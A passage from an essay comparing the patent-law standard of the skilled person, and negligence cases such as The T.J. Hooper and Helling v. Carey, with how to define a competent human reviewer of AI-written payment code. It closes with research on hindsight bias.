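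AI developers have a similar reason to change their description of the reviewer. A company that wants permission to deploy a coding agent has reason to describe its reviewers as highly capable, since it is relying on them to stop faults. If a flaw later causes 60,000 customers to be charged twice, the company has reason to say the flaw was too subtle for any competent engineer to catch. Both claims could be true, because the company may have been relying on its engineers to catch other faults. But a regulator could make the company commit to one description of its reviewers before deployment and hold it to that description afterwards.

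### Who may speak for the skilled person

Nobody can call the skilled person as a witness, so courts rely on experts who testify about what such a person would have known and done. The Federal Circuit set a minimum qualification for these experts in *Kyocera Senco Industrial Tools Inc. v. International Trade Commission* (2022). Kyocera had accused a competitor, Koki, of importing nail guns that infringed its patents. The judge at the International Trade Commission, an agency that can block infringing imports, adopted Koki's definition of the skilled person. It required at least two years' experience designing powered nailers for someone with a master's degree in mechanical engineering, five for someone with a bachelor's degree, and ten for someone with neither.

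Kyocera's expert, John Pratt, had advanced engineering degrees and long experience with tools that drive fasteners, but he had never designed a powered nailer. The judge let him testify about whether Koki's products fell within the literal wording of the patents, but not about whether they were equivalent to the patented tools. The Federal Circuit held that he should not have testified on either question from the skilled person's point of view. The court reasoned that a witness without at least ordinary skill has no relevant expertise. *Patent Expert Witnesses After Kyocera* (Potter, 2023) reports that commentators saw the decision as a significant shift.

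There is no corresponding upper limit. The judges repeated an earlier case's point that it would be absurd to disqualify an exceptional expert for being "not ordinary enough". They did not decide how far a skilled person may rely on information from others, which could matter if an expert based an opinion partly on an AI model's analysis.

The minimum is easy to check because it consists of degrees and years of experience, but these may not track ability. Pratt could have understood nail guns better than many engineers who had designed them for two years. Kyocera also seems not to have foreseen the consequences of accepting Koki's definition. Similarly, an inquiry that let one party define the competent reviewer might decide whose evidence counted without realizing it.

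Two years later, in *Osseo Imaging, LLC v. Planmeca USA Inc.* (2024), the Federal Circuit considered whether an expert witness must have had the necessary skill at the time of the invention. The case concerned X-ray systems that build three-dimensional models of teeth and bones. The skilled person had a degree in electrical or computer engineering and three to five years' work in diagnostic imaging. Planmeca argued that Osseo's expert, Omid Kia, did not gain that experience until eight to ten years after the 1999 invention. The judges held that this would not disqualify him even if it were true, because an expert can gain the skill later and then learn what people in the field knew at the time. Planmeca could still use the gap to attack his credibility in cross-examination.

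That rule is practical, especially in young fields where few people had the skill on the relevant date. But it relies heavily on experts to set aside what the field has learned since. An expert who joined the payments industry after researchers described a new pattern of failure would have to reconstruct how the code looked to people who had never heard of that pattern.

Together, the two decisions would let the most capable expert available testify about the double payments, perhaps the engineer who designed the simulator that would have exposed the flaw. But the designer's own performance wouldn't become the standard. The designer would have to testify about what an ordinary reviewer would have noticed, and might be bad at judging that. Similarly, a model finding the flaw within a minute would show that the flaw could be found, but would be little evidence of how many engineers would have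 found it.

### Why the inventor's own ability does not count

*Standard Oil* treats inventors as a class of people who have something that ordinary workers lack, so an inventor's personal talent has no bearing on whether they get a patent. If courts instead asked whether the actual inventor found the invention obvious, a brilliant chemist might lose a patent that a mediocre one would have won for the same compound.

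In AI oversight, the agent that wrote the payment code is in the inventor's position because it produced the work under review. Under the reasoning in *Standard Oil*, the agent's ability does not determine the level of skill expected of a competent reviewer. A company could switch to a much stronger agent without changing what it may expect of an engineer who reads the code for forty minutes.

Courts have sometimes considered the inventor's own background when setting the level of skill. The list of factors in *Environmental Designs v. Union Oil* (1983) begins with the inventor's educational level, although the USPTO's recent summary of the factors omits it. Durie and Lemley warn that this factor can make the test circular by giving the skilled person the insight behind the invention. They cite a 2006 decision in which a judge concluded that the skilled person had a doctorate, partly because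 the technology was absent from the scientific literature and would therefore have taken a scientist with a doctorate to address. The judge thus treated the work's novelty as a reason to raise the level of skill, which makes the work look more obvious.

### Daiichi Sankyo v. Apotex

The choice of skilled person can change whether a court finds an invention obvious, as *Daiichi Sankyo v. Apotex* (2007) shows. The patent covered a way to treat bacterial ear infections by putting the antibiotic ofloxacin directly into the ear. The trial judge decided that the skilled person was a paediatrician or general practitioner who had treated ear infections and knew about antibiotics, and held that the treatment would not have been obvious to that doctor. The Federal Circuit found that the judge had clearly erred, and that the skilled person either developed drugs and treatments for the ear or was an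 ear specialist with training in drug formulation. It reversed and held the invention obvious.

Mandel objects to how the judges arrived at the specialist. They began with the inventors' own expertise, then reasoned that a general practitioner could prescribe the treatment but "would not have the training or knowledge to develop the claimed compound". Mandel calls this reasoning tautological, because it rejects the ordinary doctor for being unable to make the invention. If a court raises the skill level whenever the person it first considered could not have made the invention, it will end up with someone who could have, and almost every invention will be obvious.

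The choice of specialist may still have been right. The judges also noted that other people in the inventors' field had similar expertise, which Mandel accepts as more relevant. They could have asked who normally tries to develop new treatments for ear infections. The answer is presumably drug researchers and ear specialists, just as a beekeeper with a broken hinge would go to a hinge maker. That argument bases the level of skill on how the field divides its work rather than on the invention. But the circular argument and the sound one lead to the same person, so a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell which one the court relied on.

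An investigator could easily make the circular argument about the double payments by reasoning that an ordinary engineer would not have seen how two data centres could retry the same payment, so reviewing this code required an expert in distributed systems, and such an expert would have caught the flaw. Each step sounds reasonable, but an investigator who chooses the expertise to suit the fault could blame the reviewer for almost anything. A fairer investigator would ask who ordinarily reviewed changes to payment systems in March, or who should have reviewed them given what was known about their risks. If that person was a specialist, the failure may belong to the manager who assigned the review to a generalist.

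### Is the level of skill defined at all?

Mandel uses *Daiichi* in a broader argument that the test for obviousness is indeterminate. A court can learn from the prior art what the skilled person knows, but "knowledge of information is different from skill", and courts have no instructions for applying the factors for skill. A court can't use those factors to settle whether the person in *Graham* was a farmer or an engineer. Courts have also left open how much time and money the person has, even though an invention that nobody would think of at once might be almost inevitable after a year's work with a budget of millions.

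Some fields barely have an ordinary practitioner. Mandel imagines a specialty that combines medical devices, drugs and nanotechnology, in which only a few people in the world have the necessary training. All of them are probably very inventive, so nearly any advance might be obvious to a typical member of the group. Frontier AI review could have the same problem. If only a few dozen people can follow how a developer trained a model, the "ordinary" reviewer is an outstanding researcher, and most actual reviewers would fall far short of a standard based on that person.

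Mandel also modeled mathematically how an indeterminate test affects the patent system. In the model, patent offices and courts grant too many patents overall, even if they apply the right standard on average. Inventors file too many applications for obvious inventions and too few for good ones. Presumably, inventors of weak ideas apply because they might get a lenient decision, while inventors of strong ones hold back because they cannot count on a patent. A vague reviewer standard could do similar damage by clearing some careless engineers and blaming some careful ones, which would give engineers less reason to be careful even if the errors balanced out.

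His remedy is to ask how probable the invention would have been for a person of ordinary skill working on the problem. This is close to a catch rate, applied to inventions instead of faults. It gives courts a definite quantity to estimate, though they would still have to choose how much time and what resources to assume that person had.

Mandel would also have courts say why an invention was difficult. The hard part of Post-it notes was having the idea, while the hard part of an HIV vaccine is making one that works. Faults differ in a similar way. Once somebody asks what happens if both data centres retry a payment, an engineer can probably confirm the flaw, so the difficulty was in thinking of the question, and a checklist might have solved that. When the choice is between two drug programmes, everybody already knows the question but nobody can answer it, so a checklist would not help.

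Durie and Lemley want courts to make the skilled person more realistic. They welcome the Supreme Court's interest in what people in a field actually know and can do, and want courts to rely on evidence of it. They would also replace the presumption of perfect knowledge with a presumption that the skilled person knows only what someone in the field could have found with a diligent search. Otherwise, they argue, courts will strike down patents on inventions that no real scientist would have thought obvious.

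Expert evidence is hard for patent examiners to test. They spend only about seventeen hours on an application, according to Mandel, and they have no opposing party to challenge the applicant's experts. Durie and Lemley admit that an examiner may have to accept an expert's statement uncritically or rely on personal knowledge that the applicant can't easily rebut. They suggest that an examiner who wants to reject an expert's statement should give specific reasons and get a second examiner to agree. They concede that two people could sometimes get patents on obvious variants of the same idea, if the second could not have known about the first.

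A deeper objection is that realism can lock in whatever a profession happens to do. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen argue that courts should shape the skilled person to serve the purposes of patent law, even if the result is artificial. The objection is stronger for reviewers than for inventors. If engineers generally approve an agent's changes after four minutes, a realistic competent reviewer also takes four minutes and misses most subtle flaws. Anyone who wants reviewers to be careful has to specify how long they should take, and cannot derive that from evidence of current practice. Evidence is still needed to find out what ordinary engineers would notice in that time.

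### How often the level decides a case

Few patent cases seem to depend on how skilled the hypothetical person is, according to *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018), a post on the patent law blog Written Description. The post responds to law professor Ryan Abbott's proposal to judge obviousness from the perspective of an inventive machine, and expresses doubt that the change would have much practical effect. On this view, the main uncertainty is what it means for something to be "obvious" to a given person, and making that person cleverer doesn't resolve it.

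The best evidence on this point comes from Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen, who read 700 court opinions closely and analysed more than 7,000 with software. They found little sign that the skilled person determines who wins. Most rulings about the skilled person included little or no reasoning or evidence, and judges were no more thorough when the technology was complex. Judges engaged with the subject only modestly more after the Supreme Court put new weight on the skilled person's abilities in *KSR*.

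A benign explanation is that the level of skill matters only when the plausible candidates would give different answers. If neither the farmer nor the engineer would have thought of the new plough, or if both would have, the court need not choose between them. Durie and Lemley note that the parties rarely argue much about who the skilled person is, which fits this explanation. A less comfortable possibility is that judges decide whether the invention looks obvious to them and mention the skilled person afterwards. Opinions with so little reasoning would look much the same in either case, so counting them cannot show which explanation is right.

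The low number of such cases in patent law is weak evidence that the level would rarely matter in AI oversight. A competent review of the payment code could plausibly mean forty minutes with basic tools or two days with a simulator, and the two standards led to opposite verdicts on the engineer. Disputes like *Daiichi*, in which the result depends on which skilled person the court has in mind, could be much more common when reviewers' tools and time vary that widely.

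### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Patent law has always allowed for inventors who are far better than the skilled person. Courts could decide what an ordinary electrician would have found obvious even when the inventor was Edison, because they measured the work against a fixed human level and ignored how good its author was. A reviewer standard therefore does not become meaningless just because an AI system outperforms every expert. Investigators can still determine what an engineer with stated knowledge, tools and time would have noticed in code written by a model that no engineer could match, even if they more often conclude that the engineer would have noticed nothing.

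The comparison also holds for how the standard changes over time. Once an invention is public, it becomes prior art, and the next inventor has to go beyond it. A published explanation of the double payments could raise the standard for reviewers in the same way, so that an engineer who missed the same flaw a year later would have a much weaker excuse. Patent law produces such explanations almost automatically, because inventors must explain their inventions in exchange for protection. There is no such bargain for hidden flaws, so reviewers learn about one only if somebody finds it, usually after it has done damage, and the company is willing to publish what went wrong.

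The consequences of exceeding the skilled person are very different, however. When an invention is beyond that person's reach, the inventor earns a patent, and the public gets something it probably would not have had otherwise. The patent system exists to encourage such work. When a flaw is beyond the competent reviewer's reach, the engineer is excused, but the customers have still paid twice. Once a patent court finds an invention not obvious, the question is settled, and the loser is a competitor who must wait for the patent to expire or buy a licence. An inquiry that finds a competent reviewer could not have caught the flaw has established only that the engineer isn't to blame. It must still decide whether the payment company, the agent's developer or the 60,000 customers should bear the loss.

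## How the required level of skill is raised when tools improve

Patent law ignores the inventor's own ability, but the level of skill it expects of the skilled person has risen since 1851. An ordinary engineer now knows more and has better instruments than a Victorian mechanic did, and courts expect correspondingly more without a new statute. In patent cases, they have also raised the level of skill by assuming that the same person can do more with the same knowledge. In negligence cases, they have required people to use new equipment, sometimes before most of their trade had adopted it. Patent offices now have to decide whether, and when, AI becomes part of the skilled person's ordinary equipment.

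### The pedal and the sensor

In older cars, the accelerator pedal pulls a cable that opens the throttle. In the 1990s, manufacturers increasingly used a computer to control the throttle, so the pedal needed an electronic sensor to turn its position into a signal. Inventors had been designing pedals that slide back and forth to suit shorter drivers since the 1970s. Steven Engelgau patented an adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor mounted on its fixed support, and the parts maker Teleflex held the exclusive licence. When its rival KSR added an off-the-shelf sensor to an adjustable pedal for General Motors trucks, Teleflex sued. KSR replied that Engelgau's combination was obvious.

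All the elements were already public. One patent, Asano, showed an adjustable pedal whose pivot stayed in one place. The advice in a second, Smith, was to put the sensor on a fixed part of the pedal assembly so that its wires would not chafe. A third, Rixon, combined a sensor with an adjustable pedal but put the sensor in the footpad, where the wires did chafe. The trial judge concluded that an ordinary pedal designer would have combined these elements.

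The Federal Circuit disagreed because it required evidence of a "teaching, suggestion, or motivation" to combine the earlier designs. It held that the trial judge should have identified what would have prompted a designer who had never seen Engelgau's pedal to attach a sensor to Asano's support. The court also assumed that designers look only at earlier work on the precise problem they are solving. Asano wanted to keep the force needed to press the pedal constant, while Engelgau wanted a simpler, smaller and cheaper pedal, so the court saw no reason for a designer with Engelgau's aim to consult Asano. It also held that it did not matter whether the combination might have been obvious to try.

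In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), a unanimous Supreme Court rejected this as too rigid and held the claim obvious. Justice Kennedy's opinion described the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can combine several patents, find a second use for a familiar part, and respond to market demand that no published article mentions. If a known problem has a limited number of predictable solutions, this person has good reason to try them, and one that succeeds as expected is probably not an innovation.

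Kennedy kept the trial judge's description of the skilled person, who had a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent experience, and was familiar with pedal controls. Congress had not changed the test either. The Supreme Court assumed that an engineer with those qualifications could draw more inferences than the Federal Circuit had allowed. It raised one of the five attributes of a competent reviewer, ability, and left the other four (knowledge, tools, time and date) unchanged.

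An inquiry into the double payments could face the same choice. Suppose one published report explains how retries can duplicate a payment, and another describes two data centres that each took charge after losing contact with the other. Neither describes what happened at the payment company. Under the Federal Circuit's approach, the engineer would be excused unless some source had suggested combining the reports. Under Kennedy's approach, an investigator could expect an ordinary engineer to combine them without such a suggestion.

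That is a more realistic picture of engineers, but it also gives investigators more freedom to imagine connections that became obvious only because of the accident. *Leading Cases* (2007), the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey of that year's Supreme Court decisions, objects that the reference to ordinary creativity invites judges to use hindsight. It adds that the older test, designed partly to prevent this, probably didn't work either. Kennedy acknowledged the danger but would not accept a rule that denied judges "recourse to common sense".

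### Tugs without radios

Kennedy wrote in his opinion that progress raises what people can expect of ordinary work, because each advance becomes part of what everyone knows. He did not explain when a new tool counts as ordinary. Courts have dealt with that question more directly in negligence cases, where they decide whether someone took reasonable care, because reasonable care sometimes requires equipment.

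In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather, met a gale the next day, and lost two barges off New Jersey. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater, some after their masters received a forecast of rising winds. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their radios, which belonged to the crew, did not work. The owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

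*The T.J. Hooper*, Whitney's case brief for an economics course, reproduces much of the 1932 appeal opinion by Learned Hand, who had used the skilled mechanic in the Wright brothers' case. The tug owner could point out that only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts must have the last word on what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave the barges great protection.

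That remark became famous, but Hand did not need it to decide the case. The trade had no settled custom, he noted, because only some tugs had radios. When some operators had thought the device necessary, he wrote, a court could at least say "that they were right, and the others too slack". Under this reasoning, a court can require a tool well before it is in common use, if the tool is cheap and reliable and somebody in the trade has already adopted it.

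### The eye test nobody gave

The Washington Supreme Court went beyond *The T.J. Hooper* in a malpractice case against two eye doctors. Barbara Helling had been their patient since 1959, mostly for contact lenses. In October 1968, when she was 32, one of them measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. She had probably had it for at least ten years, and she had lost almost all her peripheral vision.

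Experts for both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma because it was so rare at that age. One of the defendants put the incidence at about one in 25,000, compared with two or three in a hundred above 40. Justice Hunter (1974), in *Helling v. Carey*, quoted Hand on trades that lag behind and held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law. The test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and Hunter thought it involved no judgment. Helling was therefore entitled to the same protection as an older patient.

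Justice Utter agreed in a separate opinion that Helling should win, but he was uneasy about calling the doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He wrote that the court was choosing which of two blameless parties should bear the loss, and that this came close to strict liability. The payment company's engineer would be in a similar position if an inquiry required a tool that no reviewer ordinarily used.

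Courts had usually deferred to medical custom. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, explains that judges and jurors often cannot evaluate a doctor's technical decisions, and that a bad result may prejudice them. Courts made exceptions when experts criticised the customary practice or when the mistake was plain to anyone, such as a sponge left inside a patient. *Helling* fitted neither exception comfortably, and in 1975 the Washington legislature passed a statute meant to nullify it. The statute required patients to prove that a doctor had fallen short of the skill, care and learning "possessed by other persons in the same profession". The court later held in *Gates v. Jensen* that the *Helling* rule had survived. The statute's wording allows that result, since a profession can possess skill that it doesn't routinely use.

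The medical premise was also weaker than Hunter supposed. *New perspectives on glaucoma screening* (1981) reports that only about one in ten people with raised eye pressure has glaucoma, and that pressure tests are justified for screening only when combined with visual field tests. The proportion would presumably be lower among young patients, who rarely have the disease. On the defendant's figure, doctors would have to test some 25,000 young patients to find one person like Helling, and would alarm many healthy people. Utter did note that further tests would confirm or rule out the disease. But a court that considers only the burden of one more test on the patient who turned out to be ill will nearly always find the test worthwhile.

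Hand had better evidence than Hunter. At least one towing line already supplied radios, so a court could see what they cost and whether they helped. Hunter had no record of routine testing in patients under 40, so he had to predict how such testing would work.

### From person to machine

Abbott, the law professor whose proposal drew scepticism on the Written Description blog, would make equipment an explicit part of the level of skill. *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) starts from the premise that the skilled person represents the average worker in a field. If average workers come to use machines that invent, invention becomes routine, and patent offices that still imagine the skilled person as an unaided human will grant patents too easily.

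Abbott's skilled person starts as a human whose level of skill depends on factors such as education and the sophistication of the field. Abbott would add "technologies used by active workers" to these factors now, because researchers already rely on computers to search the literature, analyse data and run simulations. A chemist with a good database knows more than one without it, even if the database is not used to generate inventions.

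The next change comes when researchers in a field ordinarily use what Abbott calls an inventive machine, a system whose contribution would make it an inventor if it were human. The skilled person is then either someone using such a machine or the machine itself. Abbott expects both versions to give the same results, because either way the average worker can invent. The first is easier to administer, but he prefers the second because the machine is doing the inventive work. His later restatement, *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), distinguishes them more clearly. There, AI represents the skilled person directly only when it has moved from helping average researchers to replacing them.

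These changes would reach some fields before others. A machine might become the standard way to find new uses for existing drugs while people still did most of the research into new drug targets, so Abbott suggests defining fields narrowly, perhaps by the patent office's subclasses. Only artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, would replace the skilled person in every field. A still more capable system would make everything obvious, which would end patents in their present form. Abbott is not very worried about this, because nobody needs a patent as an incentive to do what machines do routinely.

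Abbott illustrates the sequence with *Mobil Oil v. Amoco*, a real dispute over catalysts for refining petroleum. The judge decided that the skilled person had at least a master's degree in chemistry or chemical engineering and two or three years' experience. Abbott then imagines this chemist with a computer that holds details of every catalyst used in any field and can test variations on a design. A catalyst closely related to one used in making ammonia might now be obvious, though the chemist's education is unchanged. Some years later in the example, chemists specify the properties they want and ask a machine for a catalyst, so the machine's ability becomes the standard.

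The patent office would still have to choose which machine to use as the standard. If one system has 35% of the market and another has 20%, using only the leader would count against the leader's own inventions, which it could easily reproduce. Abbott therefore prefers to test an invention against all the main systems and reject it only if it would be obvious to all of them. He would also limit the time, perhaps to a day with access to all public data, because a computer that generates half-random designs might eventually produce anything. The audit and AI rules don't specify how much time the reviewer has, but Abbott had to specify it once he replaced the human with a machine.

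A common-use trigger also requires someone to know which tools are in common use. Abbott would make applicants disclose when a machine has done an inventor's work, so that the patent office could tally the answers by field. Applicants may not be candid if their answers make patents harder to get. Haque, Rose and DeSetto (2024) make that criticism of the USPTO's reliance on applicants to disclose AI's contribution to an invention, in *The Non-Obvious Razor & Generative AI*. They would instead assume that the skilled person has widely available generative AI, because anyone with basic knowledge of a field can use it. That avoids asking how each invention came about. Availability is also easier to establish than use, but a tool may be available to everyone in a field and still play no part in most people's work.

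### Does a better tool make the result obvious?

Few cases depend on the level of skill, and *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* raises another difficulty. A machine's answer depends on the problem someone gives it, and for many inventions the hard part was noticing the problem. The machine may easily solve a problem that an examiner has written down, but by writing it down the examiner has already supplied part of the invention. Likewise, an investigator who asks a model whether the payment code is safe when two data centres lose contact has already supplied most of what the engineer failed to see.

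The post also argues that ease of invention is sometimes the wrong thing to measure. A promising drug may be easy to identify and still need a patent, because the company has to recover the cost of clinical trials. Raising the level of skill assumed of the skilled person would deny patents to drugs that nobody would develop without them.

In *AI Patents and the Self-Assembling Machine*, Burk (2021) argues that AI changes patent law much less than Abbott claims. Courts have never refused a patent because an invention was easy to make, and they allow patents on accidental discoveries. The test is whether an ordinary practitioner would have foreseen or routinely arrived at the particular result in the patent, not whether they could have expected to find some solution.

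Burk's main comparison is with monoclonal antibodies, which biologists made by fusing antibody-producing cells with cancer cells. The method became well known, but nobody could predict which antibody a fusion would produce, and researchers might make hundreds of fusions before finding a useful one. A biologist could therefore expect to get an antibody without being able to foresee the one that ended up in the patent. Burk applies the same reasoning to AI. He cites Federal Circuit decisions under which a result may not be obvious if researchers had to vary every parameter, or try many possibilities, without guidance about which would work, and he says machine learning operates this way.

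*AI and inventive step* (2026), the law firm Carpmaels' guide to European practice, reaches a similar conclusion. European examiners ask what the skilled person would have done, which is narrower than what that person could have done. Even if the skilled person would have used AI, they might have chosen a different model, trained it on different data, or picked a different result from its output. An AI prediction may also give little reason to expect success until someone tests it in a laboratory.

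Some of Burk's case is outdated. He wrote that there was no serious prospect of machines with general cognitive abilities, and that AI systems find only what people designed them to find. That description is hard to apply to a model that edits and runs software on its own. But his legal point does not depend on how capable the machines are. Under Abbott's test, too, the question is whether a standard machine would reproduce the particular invention, so he and Burk disagree mainly about how often it would.

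The same distinction matters for reviewers. If most engineers use an AI tool, an inquiry should assume that a competent reviewer would have used it too. But a tool that finds thousands of faults a day may still miss the double-payment flaw, so the inquiry also needs to know how often engineers using the tool catch that particular flaw.

### Can machines have flashes of insight?

Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, accepts more of Abbott's argument than Burk does but argues that some inventions would remain patentable even if a computer took the skilled person's place. He distinguishes methodical experiment, which he associates with Thomas Edison, from sudden insight, which he associates with Nikola Tesla. In his view, AI will make Edison's kind of invention obvious because it can experiment endlessly and predict what known elements will do in combination. But he argues that AI cannot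 have a flash of insight that goes beyond the patterns in its training data, so inventions that come from such flashes would still be patentable.

Around 1940, the Supreme Court required an invention to reveal "the flash of creative genius", and critics complained that this made patents depend on an inventor's state of mind. Congress abandoned the test in 1952 by providing that the way someone made an invention should not count against it. Perritt uses insight as a sign that nobody could have reached the result by systematic work, and does not want to revive the old requirement. His argument therefore depends on the factual premise that machines cannot reach the results that people reach through insight.

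Mathematics offers a hard test of that premise, because generations of able people have worked methodically on its famous open problems without solving them. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Three days earlier, an Anthropic mathematician had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude.

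Perritt could reply that the models used Edison's method, an enormous search without insight. That may be true, and nobody can settle it by reading the proofs. But the reply defends his claim about how machines think while undermining the claim he needs for patents. If a search can reach results that people thought would take great insight, an examiner cannot infer from a human inventor's flash of insight that a machine would not have found the same thing. The inference is even weaker because two companies' models proved VP ≠ VNP at almost the same time, and courts sometimes treat near-simultaneous invention as evidence that an invention was obvious.

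These results do not show that Abbott's last stage has arrived. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, which gives a model a clear signal of success that a designer of pedals or drugs rarely has. Leading companies also produced these proofs, with expert guidance in at least the case of the Riemann hypothesis, so the proofs show what the best systems can do when exceptional people use them. Patent law has never set the level of skill by exceptional inventors such as Edison, and an exceptional machine does not count as the skilled person until ordinary workers in the field start using it.

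### Where the patent offices stand

In its April 2024 request for comments, the USPTO asked six questions about how AI affects the skilled person. In Question 6, it asked whether the "person" has to be human and how the availability of AI affects that person's level of skill. In Question 7, it asked how, if at all, it should determine "which AI tools are in common use", and whether to presume that the skilled person in a particular field knows and uses them.

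Questions 8 and 9 cover what might change if the skilled person has AI. More information may count as common knowledge, and technical terms in a patent may carry a different meaning. Examiners normally consider only prior art from the inventor's field or relevant to the inventor's problem, and the USPTO asks whether that limit still makes sense when AI can search every field. It also asks how to judge whether a result was predictable when the AI gives varying answers. Question 10 covers the risk that a model has learned from information published after an invention's filing date, since examiners must judge the invention as of that date. In Question 11, the USPTO asks how the skilled person's access to AI affects enablement, in particular how much experimentation a patent may leave to its reader.

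Commenters had already disagreed in earlier consultations. In response to a 2019 request, some argued that machines are not persons and so cannot affect the test, while others thought the existing factors could accommodate AI. Many expected AI to change the assessment, though some warned against assuming that it had reached every field. At a USPTO meeting in 2022, one panellist suggested raising the level of skill where the use of AI is common practice. Commenters split most sharply in 2023, when some said that using AI should not make an invention any more likely to be obvious, and others wanted the office to treat AI's contributions as obvious, either automatically or unless the applicant proved otherwise.

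The 2024 request did not announce a new practice, and the USPTO's guidance on AI-assisted inventions from that February concerned who counts as an inventor. Commentators in 2026 still treat the level of skill as unsettled. Perritt discusses a skilled person equipped with AI as a standard that courts and examiners may adopt, and Carpmaels finds it unclear whether AI has become a routine tool even in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals.

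A European Patent Office judge said in January that AI was forcing a reassessment of who counts as a skilled person, and that the threshold for obviousness might have to change as the technology spread (Clarke-Williams, 2026, *European Patent Office judge says AI could force change in obviousness threshold*). In August, Carpmaels still expected the core legal test to stay the same in the short term. These views are compatible because a patent office can keep asking what the skilled person would have done while assuming that this person has better tools.

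### Applying a common-use rule to code review

The most workable rule in this debate is that a tool raises the required level of skill once people in the field commonly use it for the task, judged as of the date of the work. Each part of that rule would affect an inquiry into the double payments.

Suppose that in March, when the engineer approved the change, 70% of teams that reviewed payment code ran an AI review tool on every change, compared with 40% of teams across the software industry. If the field is payment code, the competent reviewer is an assisted reviewer, meaning a human who is assumed to use AI tools. If the field is software in general, the reviewer is assumed to work without them. The narrower definition is better here because teams that handle money have reason to take precautions that would be excessive for a photo-sharing app. But the investigator should choose the field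 before looking at the adoption figures, because otherwise they could pick whichever field gives the answer they want.

Common use has to include how people use the tool. If most teams let it comment on a change for a minute or two, while a few specialists have it work through possible network failures for an hour, the competent reviewer gets only the minute or two. If 45 of 100 engineers would catch the flaw with that help, up from 30 without it, the catch rate of 0.45 is still below a threshold of 0.5, so the engineer is not at fault. When teams are divided between two leading tools, Abbott's preferred method would blame the engineer only if reviewers using either tool would reach the threshold.

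Dates are harder to handle for AI than for radios. A tug's master in 1928 could not have learned of the gale from a radio built in 1935, but a model released in December may have been trained on research published in June that describes this type of flaw. An investigator who tests the code with that model judges the engineer against both greater ability and later knowledge. The right version to test with is the one available in March, but developers withdraw old models, so the investigator may have to rely on records of what the tool flagged at the time. Such records could also help with the USPTO's seventh question, because logs of which tools companies run on each change could let investigators measure common use directly instead of relying on what firms say about themselves.

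The rule has a weakness that matters more for reviewers than for inventors. A single patent applicant can't do much to lower the skill of a whole field, but software companies collectively decide what is common in code review, and they save money if it stays undemanding. Practice can also get worse. Faros AI found that developers were merging more changes without any review, and a standard based only on common use would fall as a result. Common use is therefore a good reason to raise the required level of skill, but not to lower it or hold it down.

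*The T.J. Hooper* offers a way to deal with an industry that lags. Suppose only 10% of payment teams use a simulator that cuts network connections at random. If the simulator is cheap and reliable and those teams have shown it works, an inquiry could find that the other teams were too lax, even though the tool is far from common use. *Helling* shows why the inquiry must also count false alarms across all the code that reviewers would have to test. Say a company approves 5,000 changes a year, five of which have a serious flaw, and the simulator catches four of those but also flags 500 sound changes. At half an hour per alert, engineers would spend 252 hours to find four flaws, or 63 hours each. That is probably worth the time to avoid charging 60,000 customers twice, but it may not be for changes that could only misplace a button.

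Even then, the engineer may not be the right person to blame. Hand held the tugs liable because they lacked proper equipment, and their owner had to pay. Hand did not fault the crews for failing to bring working radios. When an inquiry requires a tool that most reviewers do not yet use, the fault likewise belongs to the company, which decides what tools its reviewers have and how much time they may spend on them.

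## Hindsight bias and the procedures used against it

After investigators have decided which tools, how much time and what date to assume, they must still estimate how many competent engineers would have caught the flaw. They already know about the double payments, and usually know which lines of code caused them. Psychologists have spent fifty years measuring how such knowledge distorts judgment, and patent lawyers have tried for even longer to keep it out of decisions about what was obvious. Warning people about this bias has mostly failed to correct it. Keeping the outcome from the people who judge looks more promising but is harder to arrange.

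### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave participants a roughly 150-word description of a historical or clinical event, along with four possible outcomes. One group read nothing more. Four other groups were each told that a different one of the outcomes had occurred, so at least three groups were told something false. Participants who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than the uninformed group did, even when it was improbable or untrue. Being told an outcome also changed which facts in the description they considered relevant.

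Fischhoff then asked informed participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they overestimated what they would have known. In a further experiment, participants overestimated what other people had known. An investigator who applies a reviewer standard has much the same task, because the catch rate c(f) is a claim about what other people would notice. Most participants didn't realise that the outcome had influenced them, so an investigator's sincere belief that they have set it aside is weak evidence that they have.

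Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 success in which Chen and colleagues tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a combined effect of only 0.12 across their comparisons. FORRT also lists a 2024 failure, which is probably the same Brazilian study because its title and wording are so similar.

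The effect also depends on what people are asked. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew an outcome gave it an average probability of about 59%, then lowered this to 49% when asked to answer as if they did not know it. Fischhoff's participants had failed at a similar task. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated events as less foreseeable after learning how they ended, but remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been.

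An inquiry therefore can't correct for hindsight by subtracting a fixed amount from its estimates. The bias is probably worse after accidents, though. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, cites research in which it was more likely after bad outcomes and grew with the severity of the harm, whereas Seda and colleagues used neutral outcomes.

### The Duluth drawbridge

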